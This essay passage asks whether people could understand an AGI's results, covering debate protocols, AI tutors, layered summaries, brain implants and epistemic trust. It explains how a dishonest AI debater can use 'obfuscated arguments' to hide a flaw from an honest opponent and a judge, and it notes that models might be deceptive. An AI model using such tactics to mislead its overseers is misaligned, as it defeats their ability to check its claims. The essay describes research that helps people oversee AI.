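*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a function gives the wrong result. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second replies that one step relies on a shared library that doesn't behave as the first system claims, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look this up in a minute and find out who was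 right about the disputed point without understanding the rest of the program. Debate therefore addresses limits of time and memory.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which debates didn't help people who were short of time, and later studies in which they did. In one of these, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who read debates between language models chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. The questions were about short stories that the models could see and the judges couldn't, so the models could often settle a point with a quotation. The judges would have understood the stories easily if allowed to read them. A debate about an idea the judge couldn't grasp would be a much harder test.

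Debate also has a problem that would remain even if the judge were perfect. Suppose a debater claims that 1,591 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor below 40, so the debater splits the claim into three parts: there is no factor from 2 to 13, none from 14 to 26, and none from 27 to 39. An honest opponent can reply that the third part is false, because 37 is a factor.

Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater can split the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater can feasibly find out which, so the honest one can't show the judge the mistake. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments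 also arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

The solution is to change what the opponent has to do. A prover, Alice, still splits her claim into parts, but the estimator, Bob, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to choose a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose there are 100 parts, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and give each part a 1 per cent chance of being the false one, which implies that Alice's overall claim is false. To win, she would have to show that one of his estimates is badly wrong, and she can do no better than guess.

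Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under these rules an honest Bob can do well on average against a dishonest Alice without needing vastly more computing power than she has. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The theorem applies to idealised debaters and doesn't establish how well the method works with real models and human judges.

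The new rules also have a drawback, because an honest Alice can lose if her argument is unstable, meaning that slight doubts about its parts could overturn the conclusion. If 200 of 300 studies show that a drug works, 40 of them could turn out to be wrong and most would still favour the drug. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments like this *stable*. Their method may reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. A single false step can ruin a long mathematical proof, which makes it quite unstable, so the method probably offers little advantage over checking the whole proof. Mathematicians can use Lean for that, and debate seems better suited to subjects where people weigh a lot of uncertain evidence.

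A judge who hears a good debate may learn something about the subject, but the rules reward the debaters only for helping the judge reach the right verdict. A debater who could win by settling a single detail would have no reason to explain the main idea.

### Tutors and layered summaries

A tutor's job, unlike a debater's, is to help someone understand. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model teach people its concepts through conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner already knows and choose explanations to suit them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves couldn't ask it why it rejected a move or request an easier example.

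Schools have already tested AI tutors on ordinary subjects. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, students who could use a standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than those who had no chatbot, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better on the practice problems and about as well on the exam as the students who had no chatbot. In a trial with Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class.

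These results suggest that a tutor can save people time, and that we can't judge how much they have learned while the tutor is still helping them. Teachers had given both the hint-giving tutor and the physics tutor correct solutions, which nobody could do for an idea that only an AGI understood.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that teaching through conversation may be less complete than other ways of studying a model, and less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because what a person learns depends partly on what they say to the model. One test would be to have people solve new problems without the model and explain their solutions to somebody who hadn't used it. Solutions that worked would be good evidence of comprehension, even if the model had been an unreliable tutor.

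Layered summaries can help when an explanation is too long to read. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. Some of the final summaries were as good as a person's, but many listed events without showing how they were connected.

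A summary of the Riemann proof could work the same way. If every layer were a tenth as long as the one below, six layers would reduce 17 million lines to 17. A reader could start at the top, choose a line, and see the ten lines it summarised. After six such steps, they would reach the code having read only 77 lines.

The reader would see only one path through the proof, however, and would have to trust the summariser about the rest. They could check summaries at random, but if one in a thousand was misleading, checking a hundred would give them only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Lean can guarantee that the code proves the theorem, but not that an English summary describes the code correctly. A summariser could also describe every part accurately and still miss the idea that connects them, as Wu's model often did with books.

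Such a summary may still be much better than none. People often understand the outline of a subject first and fill in the details they need later. A mathematician who used the outline to prove something new would have good evidence that the outline was right, since a false one would probably have made the proof fail.

### Connecting brains to computers

The other approach is to add memory and speed to the brain, as Deutsch expects people to do. The closest existing technology is the *brain-computer interface*, which records brain activity and translates it into text or cursor movements. It is mainly meant to help people who can't speak or move.

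The speeds are still modest. Paradromics, which makes these implants, says the first patient with an implant from its competitor Neuralink communicated at about 4 to 10 bits per second. It also says academic researchers have decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute. Under the assumptions Zheng and Meister used for typing, that speech rate is about 5 bits per second, half the rate of a good typist.

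In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) reported over 200 bits per second in a preclinical test of the company's device. They estimated about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and 1 for devices inside blood vessels. These are the company's own figures, and the test measured how much information the device could transmit, not how fast a person could communicate with it.

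Zheng and Meister doubt that faster implants would help healthy people much, because thought seems to run at about 10 bits per second. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* disputes this and argues for devices with high data rates. Both could be partly right, because a device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to work out which word someone is trying to say, even if the person produces only two or three words per second.

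All of these figures are for getting information out of the brain, while comprehending an AGI's explanation would mean getting it in. Cochlear implants already do this for many deaf people by stimulating the hearing nerve, but the wearer still has to listen to a lecture and think about it. Even if an implant could deliver 200 bits per second, a gigabyte would take about 15 months, and the person would then have the information stored but not yet understood. Faster data transfer alone wouldn't extend working memory either, because that would require letting the person relate more ideas to one another at once.

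If engineers did manage it, we would still have to decide who was doing the understanding. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argued that it plays the same role for him as memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

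Even if they are right, the notebook extends Otto's memory more clearly than his comprehension. It could hold a proof as easily as an address, but he might not be able to follow a line of the proof. A more advanced implant that worked out new cases for him would make the question harder. Turning it off to see what he still understood wouldn't be a fair test, since people also lose abilities when part of the brain stops working.

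Whether a person with an implant comprehends something depends largely on whether they still do the thinking, as the physicist does with her memory device. If the implant does all the thinking and the person only feels a sense of insight, it is closer to the truth to say that an AGI attached to their head understands. Many cases would fall in between, and engineers could turn the first kind into the second by gradually improving the implant. So even if Deutsch is right that people can extend their brains without limit, some might reasonably deny that the result is still a human who comprehends.

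### What would limit the AGI

An AGI would have limits too, and they would affect how large its advantage over people was. Its memory would be finite, and a bigger memory would take longer to search because signals can't travel faster than light. If an AGI filled a computer as wide as the Earth, a signal would take about 0.04 seconds to cross it. In that time, a processor running at a billion steps per second could carry out more than 40 million steps. Such an AGI would have to do most of its thinking in separate regions that exchanged occasional messages, so it couldn't consider everything it knew at once.

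Some problems would require too much computation for an AGI as well. In the debate about the 600-digit number, both debaters are powerful machines, and neither can find the factors. An AGI could therefore determine that an argument was wrong without being able to locate the error, just as people can.

It might also understand little about how its own mind worked. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers that could read a million at a time would need a million readings to read them all, and it couldn't tell what it had learned just by reading them. It would have to study itself with the same kinds of tools interpretability researchers use. It could work faster than they do, and its designers might have made it easier to study than today's models. But if it ran on an ordinary computer, it would still have the narrow blind spot Charlesworth described.

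An AGI would therefore have to accept many of its own conclusions without rechecking the reasons, as people do when they rely on experts. The philosopher John Hardwig discussed this kind of reliance in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, where one example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Some had built equipment, others had collected or analysed data, and no single author could have done all the work or justified every part of the result. Hardwig concluded that people can rationally believe something without having the evidence themselves, as long as they have good reason to think somebody else has it. He thought that insisting on working everything out for oneself would often be less rational.

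If an AGI consisted of thousands of copies working on different parts of a problem, each copy would have to decide whether to trust the others' results, much like one of the physicists. The copies could share information faster than physicists can, and they would have fewer reasons to compete for credit. But if they all started from the same model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

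Hardwig's argument makes relying on an AGI seem less strange, since most people already accept most of science on trust. When a patient trusts a doctor, though, other doctors can usually explain the treatment and point out errors, and the patient could have trained as a doctor. If no person understood an AGI's result, people would have to rely on the AGI's track record, independent checks like those on the Riemann proof, or other AI systems' assessments. These might give them excellent reasons to believe the result, but unlike Hardwig's physicists, they couldn't ask a colleague to explain the part they didn't understand.
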